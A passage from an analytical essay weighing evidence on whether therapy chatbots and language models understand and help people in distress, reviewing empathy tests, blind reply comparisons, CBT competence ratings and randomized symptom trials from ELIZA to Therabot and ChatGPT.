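The first premise of the either-or claim was that therapy helps only through a helper's understanding or through the client thinking aloud to a listener. Unguided programs provide neither, but they teach a method and set tasks, and they help with insomnia, depression, social anxiety and probably obsessive-compulsive disorder. The lay counsellors are also evidence against the third premise, that a listener should add nothing, because they added a great deal of structure and their clients did well.

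Worksheets can deliver some parts of therapy with no empathic ability, so the sixth premise, that every part of therapy needs the same empathic ability, is hard to maintain. This doesn't contradict the finding that clients of more empathic CBT therapists do better. Empathy may improve an exercise that also works without it, and a cold therapist can put a client off in a way that a book can't.

This evidence is less clear about the premises on partial understanding. Programs can't misread their users because they don't try to interpret them, and lay counsellors have normal human empathy, so neither tests those premises. The closest case is the online guide, who knows a client only through a few typed lines a week. Guided programs do slightly better than unguided ones, and about as well as therapy in person, whereas they should do worse than unguided ones if partial understanding did more harm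 than good. But nobody measured how well the guides understood their clients, and a guide who mostly comments on worksheets has few chances to misread someone badly.

These findings apply mainly to problems for which CBT has a standard exercise, and to people willing to do it. For post-traumatic stress disorder, the evidence supports programs with a guide but not programs alone. *New Insights and Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Health Anxiety* reports more consistent results with a guide than without one. People with severe depression benefit from a program alone, but much less than they would with a guide. The trials provide almost no evidence about grief, or about the kind of therapy in which Mark came to talk about his parents, which has no worksheets.

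## How well language models understand and answer distress

Unlike a workbook, a generative chatbot tries to interpret its user in almost every reply. The either-or claim assumes that such a program has middling ability, between ELIZA and a good therapist, but this is only accurate if its abilities are all at about the same level. Researchers have tested several of them separately: working out what someone feels, wording a reply, connecting the things a client has said, choosing and adapting a technique, and judging when to speak. Most of these studies used models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4. The models people use at the end of 2026 are much more capable, so some of the weaknesses the studies found may already be gone.

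### Working out what someone feels

The Situational Test of Emotional Understanding describes an event and asks which feeling it would probably cause. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) gave the test to 11 models between June and November 2024. GPT-4o got 80% of the answers right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 71%. Psychology students in Sydney had averaged 71% in earlier research. The same three models got perfect marks on a set of stories about white lies, bluffs and misunderstandings, but the human comparison groups for those stories were children, with eight-year-olds scoring highest.

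Napiwotzki, Laue and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression*, used a test closer to therapy. They wrote ten scenes in which a patient reacts to something, for example by crying over a task that proved too hard. In April and May 2024, six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, and eight psychotherapists in training, seven of whom were already treating patients, described what the patient was probably feeling and thinking and then wrote a reply. Two licensed therapists rated the answers on five-point scales without knowing who had written them. For anticipating the patient's thoughts, the models averaged 4.5 and the trainees 3.5, and every model scored higher than every trainee. A workshop and five weeks of study then raised the trainees' average to 4.0.

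The people in these tests are invented, and they feel what a psychologist would expect. A model trained on vast amounts of text should be good at predicting such feelings. It could still misjudge someone like Mark, who wasn't worried about money, though many people in his position would be. Neither study checked the models' guesses against what a real client reported feeling.

The models were also much less consistent with faces than with text. Williams and Rosman showed three of them pictures of people's eyes and asked which of six emotions each pair expressed. GPT-4o averaged 83% and master's students in Milan averaged 67%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 40%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised happiness only 6% of the time.

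All of these tests measure mentalizing, which psychologists also call cognitive empathy. Williams and Rosman tested affective empathy, or affect sharing, with the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which asks people about their own emotional reactions to others. GPT-4o scored 14, while psychology students in earlier research averaged about 44.5. Williams and Rosman conclude that the models are well below human level.

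The researchers got that 14 by telling the models to answer as if they were assessing their own emotional experiences. A person can answer such questions from memories of having felt something, but a model's answer depends on how its makers trained it to describe itself. The score therefore shouldn't be read as a measurement of feeling, and a company could probably raise or lower it without changing how the model treats anyone in distress. Williams and Rosman themselves note that psychologists question what these questionnaires measure even in people.

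### Blind comparisons of written replies

*When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) compared replies to couples written by professionals and by ChatGPT. The researchers wrote 18 vignettes, each a short scene in which one partner says something difficult to the other. Thirteen professionals, most of them psychologists, wrote replies knowing that they were competing with ChatGPT, and voted for the best human reply to each vignette. The researchers picked the best ChatGPT reply to each, using replies from GPT-4. In March 2024, 830 Americans read one of the two replies to each vignette, chosen at random, and guessed who had written it.

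Participants did little better than chance at telling the therapists' replies from ChatGPT's, correctly identifying 56% of the therapists' and 51% of ChatGPT's. They also rated each reply on five criteria, such as whether it was caring and understanding. Total scores could range from 5 to 35, and ChatGPT averaged 27.7 and the therapists 26.1.

Hatch and colleagues report this as a very large effect, d = 1.63. That is hard to reconcile with a gap of 1.6 points, because ratings would typically have to vary by only about one point. Elsewhere in their results the spread is about three points, which would make the effect roughly 0.5, still a respectable lead over professionals who were trying to win.

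Other comparisons had similar results. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024, most of them about physical illness. In 13 of them, raters found at least one chatbot significantly more empathic than the professionals. The two exceptions were both in dermatology. Across the 13 studies that the reviewers could pool, all of which used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, chatbots led by 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. GPT-4's lead (1.03) was larger than GPT-3.5's (0.51), but not significantly. In the one study with mental health professionals, GPT-4 led by 0.97 standard deviations.

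*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews the psychological research and reaches the same conclusion, but adds that ratings fall when people think a reply comes from AI. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 19 effects in the meta-analysis behind that review favoured AI, with an average of g = 0.54. Another review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), found that chatbots were generally at least as empathic as physicians in eight studies, but some of these are also in Howcroft's review, so it adds less new evidence than it seems to.

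Part of ChatGPT's lead comes from its longer replies. In the best-known study, by John Ayers and colleagues in 2023, doctors answering strangers on Reddit wrote a median of 52 words, while ChatGPT wrote 211, according to Quartz. Raters called 45% of ChatGPT's answers empathic and under 5% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteering between other tasks, so the study is a poor test of how much empathy a doctor can show. ChatGPT's replies to the couples were also nearly twice as long as the therapists'. When Hatch and colleagues had software score those replies for empathy, ChatGPT's advantage shrank from 0.75 to 0.25 after they adjusted for length and word types, and was no longer distinguishable from zero, but 36 replies were too few for a precise estimate.

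Language models' lead also seems to shrink when they are compared with therapists doing their ordinary work. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (2026) describes an experiment in which clinicians rated replies to messages like those that patients send in guided internet CBT. The clinicians did not know the source of the replies, and their ratings of a language model and of therapists were within 0.22 points of each other on five-point scales. In their comments, they called the model's replies polished and empathic, but sometimes excessively so, and not challenging enough. They found the therapists' replies rougher but more concrete and personal.

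### A template that people like

Gueorguieva and colleagues studied what people like in the models' replies. They identified ten tactics that a reader can recognize in a text, including paraphrasing, validating a feeling, giving advice, asking a question and disclosing a similar experience, then marked where each occurred in replies to people who had posted about their troubles on Reddit.

The models mostly used the same few tactics in the same order. If Mark had posted his sentence about Christmas, a typical reply would go something like this:

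> I'm sorry you had to deal with that. It sounds as if your father took an interest in your brother's job but only asked whether you needed money, and it makes sense that this hurt. You could tell him how the question came across, or bring up an audition yourself. Your feelings are valid.

This invented reply opens with sympathy, paraphrases, validates, advises and validates again. The full pattern matched 83% to 90% of replies from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, but 40% of those from hired writers with a background in psychology. In a second sample, it matched 60% to 83% of replies from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, but 6% of popular comments by Reddit users. When the pattern matched a model's reply, it covered most of the text. Raters still found the models more empathic than the human writers in the first sample.

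Mark could reasonably be pleased with that reply. Unlike ELIZA's, it connects both halves of his sentence. But it states that he was hurt instead of asking, and gives advice before he can answer. In the first sample, 6% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies contained a question, compared with 11% of Llama's and 1% of Qwen's.

The task discouraged questions because nobody would answer them. Courses for human counsellors also teach people to paraphrase and validate, so following a formula isn't necessarily a fault. We don't know how the pattern feels to users by the twentieth message, when they have had time to notice it.

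In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), the psychologist Mark Thornton compares such replies to the wisdom of the crowd. If hundreds of people guess the weight of a cow, their errors largely cancel out and the average beats most individual guesses. A model trained on the words of countless people consoling each other may similarly lose the clumsy remarks that any one of them would make. Thornton says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that averaging "wears off the sharp edges". This would explain how a model can beat most professionals at a single reply without any unusual insight into the person. It might also explain why clinicians found the human replies more personal, since averaging would also remove some of what makes a reply distinctive.

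### What a single reply leaves out

The person who rates a reply is usually not the person it is for. In Howcroft's 15 studies, none of the raters had asked the original question. A stranger might well find "It sounds as if money is a real worry at the moment" caring, but only Mark could tell them that it was wrong.

The model also doesn't have to do anything next, such as recover from a wrong guess, remember what Mark said last week, or tell him something he would rather not hear. The human professionals were also often at a disadvantage, because they answered their own patients with the records in front of them in only two of the 15 studies.

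Raters are also better at judging some aspects of empathy than others. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), experts, paid members of the public and three language models judged 200 supportive conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, experts agreed well about whether a supporter had given practical advice (0.77) or explored the other person's experience (0.76). They agreed much less about whether a supporter had demonstrated understanding (0.43), and less still about whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's feelings and experiences (0.29). The public's ratings were less reliable than the experts', and most of the blind comparisons rest on a single question about empathy. Those comparisons are therefore good evidence that GPT-4 wrote replies that sound understanding,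 but weak evidence about how much it had understood.

*Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (2026) found only ten studies of models giving therapeutic support, and half of them still used vignettes.

### Connecting what a client has said

*Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with human counsellors over whole sessions of CBT. The counsellors were laypeople with 25 to 40 hours of training who counsel strangers by text on the site Cheeseburger Therapy. Seven of them had spent 18 months refining the model's instructions. The researchers took 27 sessions that clients had agreed to make public, gave GPT-4 the clients' messages in order, and had it write the counsellor's replies. Three licensed psychologists then judged both versions without knowing which was which.

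In one session, a client who described panic attacks also mentioned his child and his cultural values. The human counsellor asked whether he had recently become a father and what his culture expected of him, and worked out that he was panicking under the demands of new fatherhood. GPT-4 had the same details but did not ask how they might be connected. The psychologists found this typical of GPT-4, which followed the CBT method closely and set a clear agenda but tended to treat everything a client disclosed as equally important.

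The model had more trouble selecting what mattered than remembering what clients said. One peer counsellor complained that its summaries read as if it had to include everything the client had said. Such a summary of Mark's account would include the father, the brother, the job and the money, but might still omit that it was the contrast that hurt him.

The human counsellors had problems too. They wandered off the subject and tried to tackle too many thoughts at once, and one took a break to feed a neighbour's dog. Based on the psychologists' comments, Iftikhar and colleagues called the human sessions moderately effective but uneven, and GPT-4's less effective.

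The method favours the humans, however. The clients had been answering a human's questions, so GPT-4 could not draw out anything new, as it might have with a live client. When a human's follow-up question had produced an extra detail and GPT-4 asked nothing similar, the researchers left the detail out. Iftikhar and colleagues recognise this limitation, so they don't report the psychologists' numerical scores. The final version of their paper came out in October 2026, but they had settled on the GPT-4 instructions two years earlier, and newer models may be better at identifying which details matter.

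Therapy also requires a helper to remember things from one week to the next, and hardly anyone has tested this ability. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (2026) lists one benchmark that covers several sessions, PsychEval, which appeared only in 2026.

### Choosing and adapting a technique

The psychologists in that study used the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which supervisors and researchers also use to judge human therapists. It has 11 items, each worth up to six points. Some cover general skills, such as understanding and collaboration, and others cover skills specific to CBT, such as finding the thought that matters most. A total of 40 out of 66 conventionally counts as competent.

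*Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, by Arthur Herbener and colleagues, used the scale to score a chatbot's sessions with real people. According to Dolan (2026) in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, 65 university students with mild to moderate problems, such as perfectionism or fear of giving presentations, each had one 30-minute CBT session with the chatbot. The chatbot ran on a locally hosted language model. A second model tracked the time and the conversation, and signalled when to move from getting acquainted to defining the problem, trying a technique and wrapping up. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts.

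The chatbot averaged 38.1 points and reached 40 in 30 of its 65 sessions. The researchers pooled 18 studies of human therapists, who averaged 40.3, about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the chatbot. The chatbot matched the therapists in the six highest-quality studies and scored about half a standard deviation higher than those in the medium-quality studies.

The chatbot did better than human therapists on the general skills, including empathy and collaboration, but worse on the specific ones, which were identifying key beliefs, leading people to their own conclusions, and fitting the technique to the person. The total obscures this difference. If the either-or claim were true, we would expect the opposite result, a program that could run exercises but could not make anyone feel understood.

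The comparison warrants caution because the raters knew they were scoring an AI, the scale is meant for recordings rather than text, and the human therapists saw different clients, some presumably much harder to treat. The study did not include students with severe distress or a diagnosis. Still, the human average is itself only just above the mark for competence. Scores of 38 and 40 are similarly middling, and ordinary therapists help people.

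Newer models showed a similar pattern in *TherapyGym* (2026), a test with simulated patients. Eight models, including versions of Gemini, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, each played the therapist for five turns, while OpenAI's o3-mini played the patient and Claude 3.7 scored them. Gemini did best, with 0.95 out of 1 for understanding. All eight struggled to set an agenda and assign homework, though five turns leave little time for homework. An AI judge may also favour the way AI writes. The weakness in setting agendas may be easy to fix, because GPT-4 set clear ones in the study by Iftikhar and colleagues, where its instructions laid out the structure of a session. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (2026) describes a complete session, scored on a scale like those used for therapists, in which the chatbot delivered some parts of the treatment well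 and others less reliably.

If models struggle with technique because they understand the client too little, making them think about the client's mind first should help. *All Therapies Are Equal* (Liu, 2025) tested this with GPT-4.1-mini, which played therapists from four schools (CBT, narrative, psychodynamic and solution-focused), with and without an added step in which it reflected on what the patient might be thinking and feeling. Across 240 sessions with AI patients, the added step did not change the patients' projected depression scores or their immediate distress. The choice of school did matter, and solution-focused therapy, a brief approach with clear rules, did best.

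Perhaps the model was already making these inferences without the extra step, or perhaps they weren't what limited its performance. The patients were also programs following scripts, and nobody knows whether such a patient benefits less from therapy when the therapist misunderstands it, as a person might. So Liu's result is evidence against one easy way to improve a chatbot, but it tells us little about how much understanding people need.

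### Timing and silence

Paula's therapist could tell from her sigh and long silence that the guess was wrong. A text chatbot would have received only the word "no". A therapist can also help by waiting, but a chatbot normally answers as soon as the user sends a message, so it leaves no pause for them to fill.

Psychologists and peer counsellors in the study by Iftikhar and colleagues complained that GPT-4 hurried through the method in long messages and lectured clients. One counsellor described it pointing out three thinking errors in a row. Another said that the client needed "some space for processing". A human counsellor held back by writing less. When a client said that training would take three years longer than expected, the counsellor simply typed "Oh wow... 3 years??", and the client explained that these came on top of four years already planned. ELIZA's "Please go on" also left users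 room to continue.

Designers can tell a model to keep its replies short and ask one question at a time, but none of these studies tested whether it would then stop asking questions at the right time. Voice systems might detect sighs and pauses, but Howcroft and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2024 and found no study comparing such a system with a health professional.

These systems have uneven abilities, which a single middling score like the chatbot's 38 out of 66 doesn't show. GPT-4 seemed more empathic than most of the professionals it was compared with in a single written reply, but over a whole session it was worse than briefly trained laypeople at noticing which detail mattered and at giving the client room to talk. On the earlier graph of benefit against empathy, such a model would be far to the right if the axis showed perceived empathy, and further left, by an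 uncertain amount, if it showed accuracy. This gap between perceived empathy and accuracy matters more to the either-or claim than the average does, because a client is less likely to question a wrong guess when the rest of the conversation sounds understanding.

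## Whether chatbots reduce symptoms, and whether more capable ones do better

If the either-or claim is right, people who use a moderately capable chatbot should end up no better off than people who get no treatment, and perhaps worse off. They should also do worse than people who use a program like ELIZA, which mostly rephrases what they say. Dozens of trials bear on the first prediction, but only a handful bear on the second, and most of those are small.

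### The Therabot trial

Dartmouth researchers had been developing Therabot since 2019 and trained it on material based on established practice in psychotherapy and CBT, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 American adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them had unlimited access to Therabot, which prompted them daily to talk. They could keep using it for another four weeks without prompts. The other 104 were on a waiting list.

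The table shows the average improvement after eight weeks and the range of effect sizes that Heinz's team reported at four and eight weeks. Improvement is in points on a different questionnaire for each condition.

| Condition | Improvement with Therabot | Improvement while waiting | Reported d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 7.9 | 4.2 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Generalized anxiety | 3.2 | 1.1 | 0.79 to 0.84 |
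| High risk of an eating disorder | 10.2 | 3.7 | 0.63 to 0.82 |

Depressive symptoms fell by 51% among Therabot's users, the figure Dartmouth's announcement stresses, but only part of that fall can be attributed to Therabot, because people on the waiting list improved by more than half as many points. The reported effect sizes may also be too high. Among people with depression, the two groups' improvements differed by 3.7 points, and individual improvements had a standard deviation of about 6, which gives an effect size of about 0.6. The larger reported effect sizes appear to come from a statistical model rather than from the raw averages. Even 0.6 would be a good result for a program that people used for about six hours in total.

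One limit on what the Therabot trial shows about partial understanding is that it compared the chatbot with a waiting list, which tends to make treatments look good. Unguided internet CBT, which involves no attempt to understand the user, had an effect of 0.72 on depression in trials that also mostly used waiting lists. Therabot's result is therefore not evidence that its conversations helped more than worksheets would.

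The other feature is that researchers were reading the conversations, ready to step in if a user seemed suicidal or if Therabot replied badly, which Michael Heinz says did not happen often. In tests of earlier versions, more than 90% of its replies had been consistent with good practice. If the either-or claim were right, the bad replies should have outweighed the good ones. They didn't in this trial, but we can't tell how much of that was due to the researchers' monitoring. Heinz says that no generative system is ready to work in mental health entirely on its own.

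### What the pooled trials show

Most chatbots have not done as well as Therabot. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises a review of 20 randomized trials of generative chatbots, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026. The chatbots reduced depression by g = 0.21 (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41), but the interval widened to include zero (−0.04 to 0.46) when the reviewers used a method that allows more fully for how much the trials differ. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 and not significant. Only two trials had a low risk of bias, 14 had a high risk, and few followed people for more than three months.

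The results of other reviews vary with the chatbots and people they cover. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) pooled trials of several kinds of AI-based chatbots. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covered generative chatbots and hybrids that combine generated and scripted replies. Two reviews from 2026 cover chatbots that deliver CBT: *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* and *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included only university students and compared chatbots with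 waiting lists and other weak controls. In the table, positive numbers mean the chatbot's users did better.

| Review | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 15 trials | 0.64 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, 14 trials | 0.30 (all symptoms together) | – |
| *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability*, 29 trials | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, 8 to 10 trials | 0.40 | 0.03 (not significant) |
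| Shao and colleagues, 3 to 4 comparisons | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| The November 2026 review, 20 trials | 0.21 | 0.14 (not significant) |

The larger of the two CBT reviews admitted only trials whose participants had at least mild symptoms at the start. This may partly explain its higher figure, since people who aren't depressed have little room to improve. By the last follow-up, the effect on depression had fallen to 0.32 and the effect on anxiety was no longer significant. The reviewers rated the certainty of all this evidence as low or very low. However, lower-quality trials don't always inflate a treatment's effect. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* pooled 15 trials and found larger effects in the better ones.

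Some chatbots may also do nothing or do harm even when the average effect is positive. Zhang's team calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a chatbot in a new setting would probably fall. It ran from −0.85 to 1.67, or from serious harm to an implausibly large benefit. The larger CBT review's interval for depression was narrower, from −0.13 to 1.23, and most of it indicated benefit.

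Effect sizes are easier to grasp as the chance that a treated person does better than an untreated one. Suppose we pick one person at random from each group and compare their final scores. If the treatment does nothing, the treated person comes out ahead half the time. If it has an effect of d, the difference between the two people averages d standard deviations, and it varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of √2, because both people vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the treated person then comes out ahead with probability

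Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For the November review, that is Φ(0.15), or 56%. For an effect of 0.8, close to what Heinz's team reported, it is Φ(0.57), or 71%, and for the 0.6 suggested by the raw averages it is 66%. Therapy with a human comes to 71% on the overall figure from Cuijpers and colleagues and 62% after they adjusted for unpublished trials.

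So a typical generative chatbot raises the odds from 50 to about 56, and for anxiety perhaps not at all. The benefit is small, and because so many of the trials are poor, it could turn out to be zero. But the estimates for depression are all on the side of benefit, whereas the either-or claim implies that such programs should do no good on average, or should do harm.

*AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports on a trial with women during pregnancy and after birth. The chatbot's makers did not build it as a therapist, so we can infer little from this result about whether a chatbot built to provide therapy can succeed.

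### ELIZA against newer programs

To find out whether understanding matters, researchers need to compare programs that differ in how much they understand. ELIZA is a convenient baseline because we know it understands nothing.

Laura Eltahawy and colleagues (2023) compared ELIZA with Woebot in a trial that Mad in America describes. They recruited 120 students who said they had anxiety or depression, and the final analysis included 65 of them. For two weeks, 18 of those 65 used Woebot, 18 used ELIZA, 15 kept a mood diary with an app called Daylio, and 14 got reading material about depression. Participants improved on average, and the four groups did not differ in depression, anxiety or mood.

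In a secondary analysis, Eltahawy's team looked at each group separately. ELIZA's users improved significantly on all four measures, the diary keepers on two, Woebot's users only on anxiety, and the readers on none. But the groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so these results don't support the either-or claim or show that ELIZA, which has no understanding, works better than Woebot, which has some. One group can reach statistical significance while another just misses it, even if they improve by nearly the same amount.

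The trial was too small to reliably detect anything but a very large difference between ELIZA and Woebot. With 18 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.95 standard deviations, which is as large as the effect of human therapy against a waiting list. It would detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations only about 9% of the time. The trial also had no untreated group, so we can't tell whether both chatbots helped or whether students who volunteer during a bad spell tend to feel better two weeks later anyway.

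*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) reports Woebot's first trial. Among 70 young adults, Woebot reduced depression more than an e-book did (d = 0.44), but not anxiety. This early version told new users that it was closer to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" than to a person, and that it could not fully understand their needs. If it helped them, it did so while denying that it had the full understanding that the either-or claim requires of a helper.

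MYLO (Manage Your Life Online) is a better match for ELIZA. Both are rule-based programs that hold a typed conversation about whatever problem the user brings. ELIZA mostly reflects users' statements back to them, while MYLO asks questions meant to help users see what lies behind the problem. Gaffney and colleagues compared the two programs in a study of 48 students in Manchester, and Bird and colleagues later did the same in a study of 213 people, mostly students. Each person had one session.

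Shao's team pooled the two trials and found no reliable difference between MYLO and ELIZA. The estimates slightly favoured ELIZA, by 0.17 standard deviations for depression and 0.19 for anxiety, but the confidence intervals were wide. For depression, the interval ran from an advantage of 0.58 for MYLO to one of 0.91 for ELIZA. Most of that width comes from the statistical method, which gives very wide intervals when pooling only two trials. The two trials had similar results, and their sample sizes alone would suggest a margin of about a quarter of a standard deviation either way. MYLO is therefore unlikely to have been much better than ELIZA, and may have been slightly worse.

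This comes closest to suggesting a dip in the middle, where a program that tries to do more than reflect does worse than one that doesn't. It is weak evidence, because MYLO picks its questions by keyword and so hardly understands more than ELIZA does, and because asking an unhelpful question isn't the same as guessing wrongly what someone feels.

### More accurate reflections

The company behind Woebot ran a trial in late 2023 that came closer to varying only the chatbot's understanding. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, randomly assigned 160 adults to use one of two versions of the program for two weeks. Both versions asked how the user felt and why, reflected the problem back, and offered an exercise, either testing a negative thought or listing things to be grateful for. One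 version used scripted rules, and the other used a language model, text-davinci-003, that was already old by then.

Each version checked its reflections with the user. When someone said that the day had been stressful and that they felt depressed, the generative version answered that the stress seemed to have left them feeling down, and asked if that was right. "Pretty much", the user replied. The researchers counted how often users confirmed that the program had understood their problem:

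| | Generative version | Rule-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Problems it reflected accurately, according to users | 98% | 69% |
| Bond with the program after three days (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Bond at the end | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Satisfaction (out of 32) | 23.5 | 24 |
| Number of sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |

The rule-based version misunderstood nearly a third of the problems users described, yet they liked it just as much and came back slightly more often. If the either-or claim were true, they should have been disappointed, but they don't seem to have been. By the earlier arithmetic, a helper who is right 69% of the time does more good than harm unless a wrong guess does more than 2.2 times as much harm as a right guess does good (0.69 / 0.31).

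One reason may be that the program asked whether it had got the problem right, so Mark could easily have said that it wasn't about the money. This supports the idea that a tentative wrong guess does little damage, though Campellone's team did not test a version that guessed confidently.

The generative version also sometimes guessed wrongly about a user's situation. When a user said only that they felt "hungover", it replied cheerfully that this can mean having had a good time and made memories. The reply sounded sympathetic, but the message didn't show whether the user was a student who had been to a party or someone who drinks alone.

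The trial did not measure symptoms, so the versions may have differed in how much they helped people, even if people liked them equally. People may also have agreed with a vague reflection of a simple feeling just to be polite. The trial was too small to settle whether the versions differed. With about 80 people in each group, the margin of error on the bond score is about a third of a point. Everyone on Campellone's team worked for the company that made Woebot at the time.

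Another set of studies tested whether varying the reflections changed what people did afterwards. In a 2023 paper, Andrew Brown and colleagues at the University of Toronto described a motivational interviewing chatbot they had built for smokers who were unsure about quitting. The first version asked five scripted questions and did not reflect on the answers. Later versions followed each answer with a reflection from a language model, and the last one also extended some exchanges. Each of the 349 smokers had one conversation with one version.

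A week later, smokers' confidence that they could quit, on a scale from 0 to 10, had risen by 1.0 point among those who got only questions and by 1.2 or 1.3 points among those who also got reflections. The standard deviation was about 2, so the difference was roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. People found the better versions more empathic than the one without reflections. The last version was the only one after which people rated quitting as more important and themselves as readier to try. But none of the four versions changed how many people tried to quit.

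Brown's team tested the versions one after another on separate groups of smokers instead of assigning people at random, so small differences between the versions may reflect differences between the groups. The pattern still fits the finding by Elliott's team that the number of reflections human therapists used made little difference to outcomes. Perceived empathy also rose without much change in behaviour, although a single conversation is unlikely to change smoking much, whatever the treatment.

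### Therapy chatbots against ordinary ones

ChatGPT in 2024 could follow a conversation far better than Woebot's scripts, but its makers had not designed it for therapy. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ChatMind, a generative chatbot that leads users through solution-focused therapy. Of 147 adults, 44 were assigned nine sessions with ChatMind over three weeks, and 60 were assigned nine conversations with ChatGPT, mostly with the GPT-4o model, about whatever was bothering them. The other 43 received no intervention.

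Compared with no treatment, ChatMind reduced depression scores on the PHQ-9 by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT by 0.44. The difference between them was 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0.46 in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. The improvement on the PHQ-9, about 2.5 points, was below the 3.3 points that researchers commonly treat as the smallest improvement that matters to a patient.

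Of the people assigned to ChatGPT, 62% finished all nine conversations, compared with 39% of those assigned to ChatMind, perhaps because ChatMind took more steps to set up and its sessions had a fixed structure. If ChatMind's technique did help, its users got less of it because they finished fewer conversations. More than a third of participants did not complete the final questionnaire, and those with a favourable attitude to AI were more likely to complete it, which would make both chatbots look more effective.

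General-purpose chatbots have not always done as well as therapy chatbots. In a 2022 study by He and colleagues, 148 Chinese students with depressive symptoms spent a week with XiaoE (a CBT chatbot), an e-book or a general chatbot. XiaoE's users ended the week about half a standard deviation less depressed than the others, and the difference was smaller but still present a month later. The general chatbot predated ChatGPT and offered small talk and practical help. It may have done worse because its language understanding was weaker or because it offered no exercises.

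These two trials suggest that a therapy program can easily outperform a chatbot that only makes conversation, but may lose that advantage against a general-purpose chatbot that is capable enough. Supportive therapy with humans is likewise nearly as effective as therapies that rely more on specific techniques.

### What equal results can show

The table shows how large a difference each comparison had a good chance (80%) of detecting, given the number of people in it.

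| Comparison | People compared | Length | Result | Detectable difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA and Woebot | 36 | 2 weeks | No difference | 0.95 |
| ELIZA and MYLO (larger trial) | 213 | 1 session | No difference | 0.4 |
| Generative and rule-based Woebot | 160 | 2 weeks | Same bond, symptoms not measured | 0.45 |
| Smoking chatbot with and without reflections | About 175 for each pair of versions | 1 session | Little difference in confidence | 0.4 |
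| ChatMind and ChatGPT | 104 | 3 weeks | No difference | 0.6 |
| XiaoE and a general chatbot | About 100 | 1 week | XiaoE better | 0.55 |

The differences between human treatments are smaller than any of these. Supportive therapy trails other therapies by about 0.2, and a trial would need nearly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that. So when a trial finds no difference between two chatbots, it may have been too small to detect one. The comparisons are still evidence against a very deep dip, in which a program that understands a little does far worse than one that understands nothing.

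Even a precise finding that two programs work equally well would have several explanations. Understanding may not matter for the problem being treated. Both programs may understand enough to help, or both may understand too little for it to make a difference. The benefit may also come from something they share, such as setting aside ten minutes to write about a problem. Including a group with no program can help narrow this down. ChatMind and ChatGPT both beat no treatment on at least one measure of depression, which we would not expect if a helper had to be near the top of the human range to do any good. The ELIZA trials had no untreated group, so we can't rule out that none of the programs helped.

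Reviewers can compare many more people by pooling the trials of generative chatbots and those of rule-based ones, as Du and colleagues did in 2025 with 15 studies. The estimated reduction in depression was 0.27 for rule-based chatbots and 0.41 for those with large language models, but the second estimate is almost uninformative because its confidence interval runs from −0.73 to 1.55. For anxiety, the estimates were 0.15 and 0.71, neither of them significant. Four of the review's five authors work for a technology company in Beijing. Li's team had also found larger effects for generative systems in 2023, when there were very few such systems to include.

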